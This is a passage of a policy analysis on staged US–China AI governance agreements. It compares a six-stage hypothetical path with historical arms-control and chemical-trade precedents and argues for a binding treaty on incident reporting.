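Governments do not have to choose one form for every step. Scher and colleagues describe a path in six stages, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and researching verification.
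2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. A formal agreement brings the limits into effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would cause.
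6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages, but neither government has promised to give notice of training runs.

The main argument for going step by step is that rivals can test one another's honesty before they depend on it. Military transparency in Europe developed this way. In the Helsinki Final Act, governments made a political commitment to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986, also a political commitment, lowered the threshold and allowed on-site inspections that a state could not refuse. In 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft. Stockholm also shows that a political commitment can provide for intrusive inspections, at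 least while the governments want it to work.

Hollis gives the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 as another example. It requires exporters of certain hazardous chemicals to respect importing countries' decisions about them. The convention turned an existing voluntary procedure into law. By then, governments knew how the procedure worked and what burdens it would place on them.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, also favours starting small. It recommends shared compute thresholds, testing before release and incident reports within about 72 hours, and argues that aviation, nuclear safety and disease control all grew from narrow, practical measures. Aviation doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because governments signed a general convention on air navigation in 1919, when commercial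 flying had barely begun.

A staged path could take too long. Fifteen years passed between Helsinki and the treaty on conventional forces. Scher and colleagues themselves warn against waiting, because more chips will spread around the world and governments may build secret facilities. Both reasons count against spending several years on voluntary disclosure. Governments might also stop at the second stage, satisfied that a hotline and a yearly report show they are doing something.

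Making a small early step binding could reduce that risk. The United States and China could turn their incident channel into a short treaty with definitions, a reporting deadline and a right to ask questions, much as governments did after Chernobyl. The treaty would not limit anyone's training, so it would be easier to accept than a cap. It would still legally require each government to report serious AI incidents, even when it most wanted to hide them.
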